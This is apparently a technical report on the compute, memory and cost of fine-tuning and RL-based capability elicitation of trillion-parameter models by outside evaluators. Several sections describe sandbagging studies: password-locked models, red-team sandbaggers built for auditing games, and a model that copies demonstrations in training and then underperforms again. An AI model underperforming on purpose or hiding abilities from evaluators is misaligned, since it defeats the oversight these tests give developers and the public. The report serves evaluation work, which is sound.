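# How Much Compute Outside Evaluators Need to Fine-Tune and Interpret Frontier-Scale AI Models

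## What outside evaluators need compute for, and how it is counted

An outside evaluator is a person or body that tests an AI model without belonging to the company that built it. University groups do this work, and so do non-profit organisations such as METR in the United States and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A good deal of it needs only an account with the developer: the evaluator sends the model questions or tasks and grades the replies, and the developer's machines do the computing. On the largest models, three other kinds of work need far more computing power ("compute" for short):

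- Fine-tuning for elicitation. Elicitation is work to find the most a model can do, as opposed to what it does when simply asked. If a short course of further training turns refusals or poor answers into good ones, the model had a capability close at hand that prompting missed.
- Training sparse dictionaries. A sparse dictionary is a large set of patterns learned from a model's internal states, only a few of them in use at any moment. It can show which concepts are active inside the model while it produces an answer, including some that never appear in the answer.
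- Running large experiments. Thousands of attempts at the same tasks, under varied conditions, can show how often a rare behaviour occurs and what sets it off, where a handful of prompts would probably miss it.

All three take more compute as the model grows. The estimates here are for frontier-scale models, meaning models about as large as the most capable ones now in use, which are assumed to have a trillion parameters or more.

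### Parameters, tokens and the reference model

A language model consists of parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. It processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For each token, the model does many multiplications and additions with its parameters, layer by layer, and the intermediate results are called activations. Fine-tuning changes parameters or adds new ones, while sparse dictionaries work on the activations and leave the parameters unchanged.

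Most very large language models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, whereas older models used all of them. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 128 specialised sub-networks, or "experts". According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, only four of them, plus one shared expert, are used at each step. Mistral (2026) puts the total at 1.05 trillion parameters and the active part at 52 billion, or about 5%. The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires, while the total determines how much memory the model takes up, because any expert may be needed for the next token.

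The worked examples all use one hypothetical reference model. It has 1 trillion parameters (50 billion active per token), 60 layers and a width of 7,168. The width is how many numbers pass from one layer to the next for each token, so reading the activations once per layer yields 60 × 7,168, or about 430,000, numbers per token.

The reference model's total and active parameter counts are within about 5% of those of Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral released for download in October 2026. The estimates therefore apply fairly directly to at least one model that outsiders can obtain and, under its licence, train further. How well they fit the leading closed models is unknown, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose their models' sizes. But the estimates are simple to scale. A model with 200 billion active parameters would need about four times as much compute per token as the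 reference model, and one with 4 trillion total parameters would need about four times as much memory.

### From tokens to FLOP

The unit of computing work is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and training it takes about 6.

The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that the 2 comes from one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Training adds a backward pass to this forward pass, which calculates how the model should change to improve. The backward pass computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the activations, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much work as the forward pass alone,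 which gives the 6. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, still uses the same factors.

For the reference model this gives:

- running: 2 × 50 billion = 100 billion FLOP per token (10¹¹)
- training: 6 × 50 billion = 300 billion FLOP per token (3 × 10¹¹)

Both rules leave out part of the cost of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the fuller formula for a forward pass, with N for the parameters in use:

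FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

The context length is the number of tokens the model takes into account at once. The paper drops the second term because it is small whenever the width is much greater than a twelfth of the context length. That assumption was safe for the short texts of 2020 but is less safe now. For the reference model, a context of 8,000 tokens adds about 7% to the compute needed to run it, and a context of 100,000 tokens adds 86%. A million tokens, the most that Mistral Large 4 accepts, would multiply the compute nearly tenfold.

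Those percentages are somewhat too high for a whole document because the formula assumes that every token attends to the full context. Tokens near the beginning have less text to attend to, and the average is roughly half the full context. Some newer designs also limit how far back each token attends. Even so, an estimate that uses only the factors 2 and 6 will be too low for long agent transcripts, which need the second term as well.

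### From FLOP to GPU-hours

AI work runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, and a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. GPU-hours in this report are for Nvidia's H100 with 80 GB of memory, which is no longer the newest chip but has a long record of published prices and measurements. Its peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Real jobs fall well short of this because processors spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves.

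Two speeds serve for all the estimates:

- 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per H100 for training and for batch processing, which means passing existing text through the model. This is a utilisation of about 30%.
- 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second per H100 for generating text, or about 5%.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) provides a check on the training speed. The university group timed a few training steps of several models on the kind of hardware academics use and extrapolated to full training runs. One of the models was Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, originally trained on about 300 billion tokens. Using the factor of 6, the full run takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The group estimated that it would take 32 days on eight H100s, which implies 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each processor, or 220 days on two H100s, which implies 3.3 × 10¹⁴.

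The assumed speed is a little below both, as it should be. A mixture-of-experts model spread over dozens of processors loses more time to communication than Pythia-6.9B, a small model that fits in one machine and uses all its parameters for every token.

In the same work, training the Pythia models with off-the-shelf settings took six times as long as it would have at the chips' full rated speed. A search through combinations of efficiency methods then made training 4.3 times faster on average. An H100 running at a sixth of its peak speed performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a little over half the speed assumed here, so a team that skips this tuning should expect to use nearly twice the GPU-hours.

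Generation is slower because a model produces one token at a time. At each step, the processors must fetch parameters from memory but do little arithmetic with them. Serving many requests together spreads each fetch over more tokens, but experiments start, stop and wait for tools, so the processors are often only partly loaded.

The generation speed is harder to check, but the limited evidence suggests that 5 × 10¹³ is a low estimate. At that speed, one H100 produces 500 tokens per second from the reference model, or 1.8 million an hour. At $3 an hour, the rental price adopted below, a million tokens cost $1.67. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for its model of nearly the same size, a retail price that presumably includes a margin. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that tracks compute prices, puts the cost of running open models on rented hardware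 at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, five to fourteen times cheaper than the estimate for the reference model. The comparison is loose because Ornn's figure assumes full utilisation and covers other models and hardware. Still, an evaluator who can keep every processor busy may well generate tokens several times faster than estimated here.

### From GPU-hours to dollars

The assumed rental price is $3 per H100-hour. Prices in 2026 have ranged widely around that:

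- The composite index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from a firm that researches the chip industry, stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026, after standing at $6.62 in the second half of 2023.
- Completed rentals from specialist cloud companies averaged $2.74 on an index of 16 October 2026, while the median advertised price that week was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).
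- Nebius, one of those specialist companies, raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported.
- Amazon's cloud service went from $5.19 in August to $5.97 in October for capacity reserved in blocks, by the account of the essayist Westenberg, in *Is Compute the New Oil?*

Large or well-connected customers pay close to $3, but a small team that rents on demand or needs a guaranteed block of machines could pay 50% more, or even double. Prices vary by provider, service type and contract, which is why S&P Global Energy launched its own daily price assessments in late 2026.

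The measures also show different trends. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported a 35% rise in H100 rents since January, based on Ornn's data, yet the transaction index for October is slightly below SemiAnalysis' figure for January. The indices cover different sets of deals, so each could be accurate for its own set. GPU-hours are more reliable for planning, and an evaluator can multiply them by whatever price it is quoted.

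Here is one full conversion. Suppose an evaluator trains the reference model on 1 billion tokens.

1. Work: 6 × 50 billion parameters × 1 billion tokens = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
2. Processor time: 3 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3 × 10¹⁴ = 1 million seconds, or 278 GPU-hours.
3. Cost: 278 × $3 = about $830.

The same steps give a unit cost for each kind of work on the reference model:

| Work on 1 billion tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
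|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 × 10²⁰ | 278 | $830 |
| Batch processing of existing text | 1 × 10²⁰ | 93 | $280 |
| Generating new text | 1 × 10²⁰ | 556 | $1,670 |

Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on one, but it costs twice as much because the processors do the arithmetic at a sixth of the speed. A FLOP count therefore understates the cost of any job in which the model generates a lot of text.

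### Why work, memory and time need separate checks

Almost anyone could afford the 278 GPU-hours the training job needs, which cost $830 and amount to less than 12 days on a single H100. But a single H100 cannot hold the model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters occupy 2,000 GB, the combined memory of 25 H100s, and training needs more memory than that. Storing each parameter in one byte would still take 13 H100s.

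H100s commonly come eight to a machine, with 640 GB of memory in total, so the two-byte version needs four machines. Those 32 processors would take about nine hours to do the job, if they had enough memory for the rest of the training. Khandelwal and colleagues priced four H100s at about $130,000 in 2024, so 32 would cost just over a million dollars at that rate. The evaluator would pay only $830 to rent them, but has to find someone willing to rent out that much equipment for a single working day at that price.

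Published hardware advice should be read with the same care. According to news.at, every example in the Mistral Large 4 documentation runs the model on eight GPUs. Eight H100s don't have enough memory to hold its 1.05 trillion parameters even at one byte each, so either the GPUs in the examples have more memory than an H100 or the weights are compressed to less than one byte per parameter.

Total work says little about elapsed time either. The estimates for Pythia-6.9B show this on a small scale:

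| H100s | Days to train | GPU-days used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not possible | – |
| 2 | 220 | 440 |
| 4 | 69 | 276 |
| 8 | 32 | 256 |

The training run is identical in every row. One processor doesn't have enough memory. Two do, but going from two to four cuts the time by more than two-thirds, probably because the extra memory lets each processor handle larger batches of text and work more efficiently. Some methods reduce the memory needed, which can make an otherwise impossible job possible, but they slow it down. A team can keep only some of the activations and recompute the others when needed, divide the model's parameters among the processors and copy them across when needed, or store the parameters in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower to reach.

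A job can also fit in memory and still take too long to be practical. Two RTX 3090s, desktop cards with 24 GB each, could train Pythia-6.9B in 7,157 days, or nearly 20 years. The smaller Pythia-1B would take 8 days on the $130,000 set of four H100s, or 108 days on two RTX 3090s costing $4,000. Whether 108 days is acceptable depends on the evaluator's deadline and on how long one project is allowed to occupy the machines. The academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed could typically hold their GPUs for days at a time.

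Adding processors shortens a job only to the extent that its parts can run at the same time. Thousands of separate test questions are easy to split across processors, but a single long attempt at a task is not, because the model has to write each token before it can begin the next. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it make attempts and reinforcing the high-scoring ones. Each new round usually needs attempts from the newly updated model, so the processors that do the updating may sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes.

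## Estimating supervised fine-tuning: little computation, much memory

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on examples of the desired output, such as worked solutions to problems like those in a test. It adjusts the parameters so that the model is more likely to write text like the examples. For elicitation, an evaluator trains the model on a few solved tasks and then tests it on others of the same kind.

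The estimate has four steps: choose the amount of data, calculate the FLOP, calculate the memory needed, and pick a method that fits the hardware. For the reference model, the computation costs less than $100, but the memory needed ranges from that of one or two eight-processor machines to that of more than 25, depending on the method.

### How many examples elicitation takes

Nobody knows everything a new model can do, so it is hard to tell whether an elicitation method has found all its abilities. Researchers therefore test these methods by hiding a known ability in a model and trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these "password-locked"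 models again, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

A few examples were enough for most tasks. When the task required long answers, as in coding and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Locks built in from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to undo, though that comparison used toy models of 18 million parameters.

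*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) added a lock designed to be harder to remove. Prompting still brought out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning did.

The UK AI Security Institute then tested the methods against a red team in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The red team built five models. Two were sandbaggers, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could. The other three were harmless, but the red team had trained them to have odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to mislead investigators. A blue team had to find the sandbaggers. In 160 person-hours without doing any training, it classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly.

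The fine-tuning worked better than that score suggests. For each model and task, the blue team took one correct solution written by a Claude Opus model, trained the tested model on it repeatedly, and kept the version with the highest score. One sandbagger, Cedar, improved so much that the team identified it with confidence. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises that involved tools, and the team ran out of working time, not GPU time, before it could set up training for those. When the researchers set it up after the game, training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

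Training on other tasks did not improve Oak's performance on the hacking exercises. Training the sandbaggers to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either, although earlier studies had recovered models' hidden abilities that way. An evaluator should therefore plan on at least one demonstration and one training run for each task that matters, because a model may be hiding its ability on only one of them.

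The method was much worse at telling sandbaggers from honest models. One of the harmless models gained 10 points on a science test, and the ordinary model that the blue team used for comparison gained 10 on a reasoning test. Oak also gained far more than the 13 points that its password unlocked, so the training did more than undo the password lock. Some of these gains may be luck, since the team kept whichever version scored highest, and chance can easily move a score by 5 points on a test of 100 questions. A higher score after fine-tuning is good evidence of what a model can do with a little training, but weak evidence that it was sandbagging before.

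Cedar and Oak were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so applying these results to a model with a trillion parameters is an extrapolation. Taylor and colleagues also warn that it may be easier to restore full performance in a model with an artificial lock than in one that deliberately underperforms without such a lock.

The estimate uses 100 million training tokens, enough, for example, for five passes through 10,000 demonstrations of 2,000 tokens each. This leaves plenty of margin, since the 512 demonstrations in the password-locking tests would come to about 10 million tokens at the same length and with ten passes.

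### Counting the computation

A run of 100 million tokens is a tenth the size of the billion-token example in the previous section, so on the reference model it takes 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 28 GPU-hours, and costs about $83.

Fine-tuning on a single demonstration takes very little computation. Twenty passes over one 2,000-token solution are 40,000 tokens, which take one H100 40 seconds to process. Testing the model after each pass on 100 questions, with 2,000-token answers, requires generating 4 million tokens. This takes 2.2 GPU-hours, about 200 times as much as the training, but still costs only $7 per task.

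Fine-tuning that teaches a model something new can need much more compute than fine-tuning that brings out what it already has. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) provide an often-used set of figures in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, and compared them by estimating a "compute-equivalent gain" for each. If a model trained with compute C performs as well after the improvement as an ordinary model trained with compute C′, the gain is C′ ÷ C. Most of the improvements had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

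The individual cases varied a lot:

- Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, cost about 0.1% of the original training compute and had a gain of more than 20 on some benchmarks.
- InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions, cost about 0.3%. Its gain was above 3,900 at following instructions, with no gain at all on many other language tests.
- Fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned set of scientific text cost about 10%, for a gain of about 5 on science benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics.

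Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Their survey also predates models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

Even 1% of the original training is a lot for a frontier-scale model. If the developer trained the reference model on 20 trillion tokens, 1% would be 200 billion tokens, which would take 56,000 GPU-hours and cost about $167,000. The 100-million-token run would be 0.0005%. Almost anyone can afford the computation for small elicitation runs like this, but the 2023 finding doesn't account for the memory they need.

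### Counting the memory for full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. The usual optimiser, Adam, sets the size of each change from running averages of the earlier gradients, and it keeps those averages in memory. A gradient is the number that tells the optimiser which way to change a parameter. A common setup needs 16 bytes for every parameter:

- 2 bytes for the working copy of the parameter
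- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, so that very small changes don't disappear in rounding
- 4 bytes for the running average of the gradient
- 4 bytes for the running average of its square

For a trillion parameters this comes to 16 TB, which takes 200 H100s, or 25 machines with eight each. That is eight times the number needed just to hold the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* similarly estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

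Activations need additional memory. If training stores one set of activations per layer and recomputes the rest, they take 0.86 MB per token on the reference model. A batch of 64 examples with 2,000 tokens each would then take 110 GB, which is small compared with 16 TB.

The 200 H100s would finish the job in a little over eight minutes, but loading the model and checking that everything works would take much longer. Renting them for an eight-hour day costs $4,800 at $3 per GPU-hour, of which the fine-tuning computation accounts for $83. Buying them would cost about $6.5 million at the 2024 price of $130,000 for four.

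A team can use fewer processors by choosing an optimiser that keeps fewer or smaller running averages, or by moving some of the numbers to ordinary computer memory, which slows training. But keeping the original parameters fixed saves the most memory.

### How LoRA works

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the model and trains a small addition to it. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. For each weight matrix W, LoRA uses the following in its place:

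W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W has N rows and N columns, then B has N rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and N columns, where r is called the rank. Their product has the same dimensions as W, so it can change every entry, but it depends on far fewer numbers. The constant α scales the addition. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

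If W is a square matrix as wide as the reference model, it has 7,168 × 7,168, or about 51 million, parameters. At rank 32, A and B together have 2 × 32 × 7,168, or about 459,000, which is 0.9% of the number in W. Only the parameters in A and B need gradients and running averages. After training, the evaluator can keep A and B as a separate small file, called an adapter, or permanently add their product to W.

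LoRA also reduces computation by about a third. Training has three parts that take roughly equal computation: the forward pass, the derivatives for the activations and the derivatives for the parameters. LoRA skips most of the last part because W doesn't change. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, including the small amount of extra work for A and B. For the 100-million-token run, that is about 19 GPU-hours instead of 28.

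The saving in memory is much larger. The frozen weights take 2 TB at 16 bits each, so LoRA needs at least 25 H100s. The adapter also takes memory. On Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter of rank 256 over all the layers has 0.70 billion parameters, so one of rank 32 has about 0.09 billion, or roughly 1% of the model. The same share of the reference model is 10 billion parameters, which at 16 bytes each take another 160 GB. With 110 GB for activations, the total is about 2,270 GB, which fits in the 2,560 GB of four machines with eight H100s each.

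Since the weights stay frozen, an evaluator can also compress them. This table gives the minimum for the weights (and, for full fine-tuning, the gradients and optimiser), without adapters or activations:

| Method | 1 trillion parameters | H100s | 10 trillion parameters | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 16 TB | 200 | 160 TB | 2,000 |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 25 | 20 TB | 250 |
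| LoRA, 8-bit weights | 1 TB | 13 | 10 TB | 125 |
| LoRA, 4-bit weights | 0.5 TB | 7 | 5 TB | 63 |

If the active parameters also grow tenfold, full fine-tuning of the larger model on 100 million tokens takes 278 GPU-hours, which still costs only $830. But even LoRA over 4-bit weights needs at least eight machines, connected closely enough to work as one.

The smallest figures are optimistic because compressed formats store extra numbers to scale the weights back up, and developers often leave parts of the model uncompressed. Kimi K2 Thinking, a one-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 4-bit form, takes up 594 GB instead of 500 GB. A machine with 640 GB would have only 46 GB left, which is too little for a rank-32 adapter and its optimiser. The evaluator would need a much smaller adapter or a second machine.

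Compression rounds the weights, which can make the model less accurate. The loss is usually small at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it depends on the method. QLoRA (2023) introduced a technique for training adapters over 4-bit weights and reported that it matched 16-bit training on models of up to 65 billion parameters. Moonshot simulated the rounding while fine-tuning Kimi K2 Thinking so that the model could adjust to it, and released the model in 4-bit form. With other models, an evaluator who compresses the weights should run the test on both the original and compressed versions before training, because compression may be the cause of a low score. A hosted copy of the original is enough for this comparison.

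### When LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning

A fine-tuning method that uses fewer resources is useful for elicitation only if it brings out as much of what the model can do. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and two large sets of training examples, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. For every combination, the researchers tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and kept the best.

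On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples, provided the adapter was large enough for the information in the data and covered all the layers, especially those that hold most of the parameters (in a mixture-of-experts model, the experts). Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even with a higher rank to make up for the missing parameters. In some tests, very large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, though both did best with small batches.

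The size condition is easy to meet. A network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and text contains roughly 1 bit of new information per token, so 100 million tokens need an adapter of about 50 million parameters. The adapter assumed for the reference model has 10 billion, about 200 times as many. The 2-bit figure is a limit for very long training, so this estimate is rough, but the margin is large enough to tolerate a substantial error.

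Thinking Machines Lab sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in this result. But Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, explains how to reproduce it with about 67% of the compute. Baseten (2025), which also sells AI infrastructure, found much the same on a clinical note-writing task. With 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each (180 million in all), adapters of rank 8 and above did as well as full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind.

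*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) does provide some evidence that full fine-tuning works better than LoRA. In 15 runs of each method on judging whether prompts are safe, full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.17 to 2.95 points for the difference. However, the learning rates were fixed in advance, and both turned out to be four times too high. In validation, this lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so the choice of learning rate could explain the whole gap. An evaluator could easily get a misleadingly low score from LoRA in the same way.

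Other recent work supports this. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that plain LoRA and variants designed to improve on it reach similar results once each has a suitable learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning and varies little across most ranks. But *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that changing the rank, starting values or multiplier α can turn a good learning rate into a bad one.

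So an evaluator should budget for several runs. Testing five learning rates three times each takes 15 runs, which on the reference model use about 280 GPU-hours and cost about $850. Four machines could finish them in nine hours. The memory needed doesn't change, because the evaluator can do the runs one after another on the same machines.

### Hosted services

An evaluator can avoid the memory problem by paying a company that already has the model loaded. With Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service, for example, the user sends training examples and instructions, and the company runs the processors. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, which lets many customers share one copy of a model in memory. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker added the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 when it opened to everyone in December 2025.

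Tinker charges by the token. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, listed the training prices due from 17 July 2026, among them these:

| Model | Parameters (active) | Price per million tokens | Price for 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion (all) | $0.44 | $44 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion (17 billion) | $6.60 | $660 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | $5.48 | $548 |
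| Kimi K2.6 | about 1 trillion | $4.84 | $484 |

So an evaluator can fine-tune a model of about a trillion parameters on 100 million tokens for less than $500, without owning any GPUs. New users get $150 in credit, enough for about 31 million training tokens on Kimi K2.6. Generating text with the tuned model costs $5.49 per million tokens. Ten tasks, each with one demonstration and the same testing as above, would cost about $2 for training and $220 for testing.

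Huynh writes for Beam, a company that rents out GPUs and so competes with Tinker. He says Tinker prices mixture-of-experts models by their active parameters. His figures fit that only loosely, since the Qwen model with 17 billion active parameters costs more to train than Nemotron with 55 billion.

With the assumptions used here, LoRA training on a model with 55 billion active parameters costs about $0.61 per million tokens on rented H100s that never sit idle, a ninth of what Tinker charges for Nemotron. But four machines rented for an eight-hour day cost $768 whether or not the training code works, which is more than the $548 that Tinker charges for the whole job. For work that fits on one machine, Huynh estimates that renting becomes cheaper once GPU utilisation stays above 40 to 50%. An evaluator who runs a few short experiments and spends the rest of the day looking at the results is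 well below that.

The closest match to the reference model on Tinker is Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and 66 layers, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed. An evaluator can therefore practise elicitation at frontier scale on Inkling, but its findings may not hold for the leading closed models.

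The company changes which models it offers. In April 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* still included Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind Cedar and Oak. In June, Tinker retired the Llama 3 family and the other models it had launched with. An evaluator can download the adapters it has trained and use them elsewhere, but repeating an experiment on a retired model requires finding other hardware with enough memory.

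### When the examples are worse than the model

The main objection to supervised fine-tuning is that it teaches a model to imitate examples, which may be worse than the best the model can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gives several reasons why this could happen.

Models may be better at some tasks than the people who write the examples. They may also work best in ways that no person would think to demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts would check less often and might well do worse. More examples wouldn't help, because they would teach the same human habits.

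The password-locking experiments support this. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden ability, however many demonstrations were used. On a task of explaining mistakes in code, even training on the correct reference answers left a large gap. Demonstrations from the model that the locked one imitates when given the password brought performance close to the maximum on every task, but nobody has those outside an experiment. The researchers thought their results weakened the conclusions of tests like Anthropic's for Claude 3 in 2024, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to look for dangerous abilities.

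A model that is trying to underperform could also notice which text is its own. It might copy the demonstrations faithfully in training and go back to underperforming when it generates its own text. Redwood Research passes on a suggestion to prevent this by splicing human-written passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that the model can't predict which kind of text comes next.

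How much this objection matters depends on why the model underperforms. If it refuses or sandbags, it can already do the task, and training only has to remove that one simple behavior. This should take few examples, and the experiments with single demonstrations support this. If the evaluator wants to know how well the model could perform using its own best methods, better examples help up to a point. A person can spend a week on a solution that an agent would produce in five minutes, or a stronger model can write the examples, as Claude did in the auditing games. The second option is unavailable when the model being evaluated is the strongest in the world.

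The alternative is reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations as long as someone can tell good answers from bad. OpenAI used it to look for the most dangerous abilities of its open model gpt-oss. In each of 50 rounds, Greenblatt and colleagues had their locked models make 640 attempts and trained them on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model's first attempts were so poor that there was little to reinforce. Where neither method works, a low score after fine-tuning sets only a lower limit on what the model can do.

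## Estimating reinforcement learning for elicitation

Reinforcement learning (RL) removes the need for good demonstrations, but the model has to write its own training text, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it only processes existing examples. At every RL training step, the model makes hundreds of complete attempts, called rollouts, and the evaluator uses compute on all of them, including the failures.

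A medium-sized RL run on the reference model takes about 12,800 GPU-hours, compared with 28 for the supervised fine-tuning run in the previous section. Published figures suggest that the actual compute could be several times higher.

### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Each step has five parts:

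1. The system picks 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each, which makes 512 rollouts.
2. A program scores the answers. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in coding it runs the answer against test cases.
3. The system compares each score with the other scores for the same question.
4. The training software adjusts the parameters so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
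5. The system copies the new parameters to the software that generates text, and the next step begins.

The comparison in part 3 gives each answer an "advantage":

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took just as much compute. RL therefore needs a lot of compute on tasks that the model almost never solves.

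Scoring takes almost no compute when a simple program can do it. In one training stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), it took 0.003 hours over 150 steps. Scoring takes more compute when another language model has to judge the answers. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the news and information company Thomson Reuters retrained an open model for legal and other professional work. Checking the factual claims in the model's research reports took several extra model calls per rollout.

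### Why generation takes most of the processor time

Processors generate text efficiently only when they work on many requests at once. An RL step starts with hundreds of rollouts, but they don't all end at the same time.

*TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2026) measured how much GPU time slow rollouts waste. On a task that involved writing database queries, 99% of rollouts finished within 36 seconds on eight H200 GPUs, but the slowest took 157 seconds. GPUs that finished early sat idle until the last rollout was done, which wasted up to 30% of all GPU time. Those still working had too few rollouts left to run efficiently, which wasted up to another 10%. Overall, the runs reached 57 to 83% of the speed possible on the same hardware. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the losses could be different on a much larger model.

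Other measurements also show generation taking up most of the time:

- over 70% in *ROSE* (2026), which studied tasks where the model acts as an agent
- 70 to 80% in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), where one training run on a 32-billion-parameter model lost half its GPU time waiting for the slowest processor
- 81% and 87% for the two models in *CantoneseLLM v2*

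With the speeds assumed in this report, generation takes 67%, slightly less than in any of these cases.

Better scheduling recovers some of the loss. Jacob and colleagues made runs up to 1.36 times faster by training on finished rollouts while the slow ones were still running, and by moving the slow ones onto fewer processors. The developers of Ring-1T, an open model with a trillion parameters, stopped generating once they had a set number of tokens and continued the unfinished rollouts in the next step. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports that this cut the time per step by about a third, with similar results. However, part of a continued rollout may come from an older version of the model, and Jacob and colleagues warn that training on such rollouts can be unstable.

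### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator trains the reference model for 1,000 steps, with 512 rollouts per step and an average of 30,000 tokens per rollout. That many tokens per rollout is enough for long reasoning, though an agent using tools could easily write more.

1. Tokens: 1,000 × 512 × 30,000 = 15.4 billion.
2. Training: 15.4 billion tokens at 278 GPU-hours per billion = about 4,300 GPU-hours.
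3. Generation: 15.4 billion tokens at 556 GPU-hours per billion = about 8,500 GPU-hours.
4. Total: 12,800 GPU-hours, or about $38,400 at $3 an hour.

The RL run takes about 460 times as much compute as the supervised run. It has 154 times as many tokens, and each token takes three times as much compute because the model has to generate it as well as train on it.

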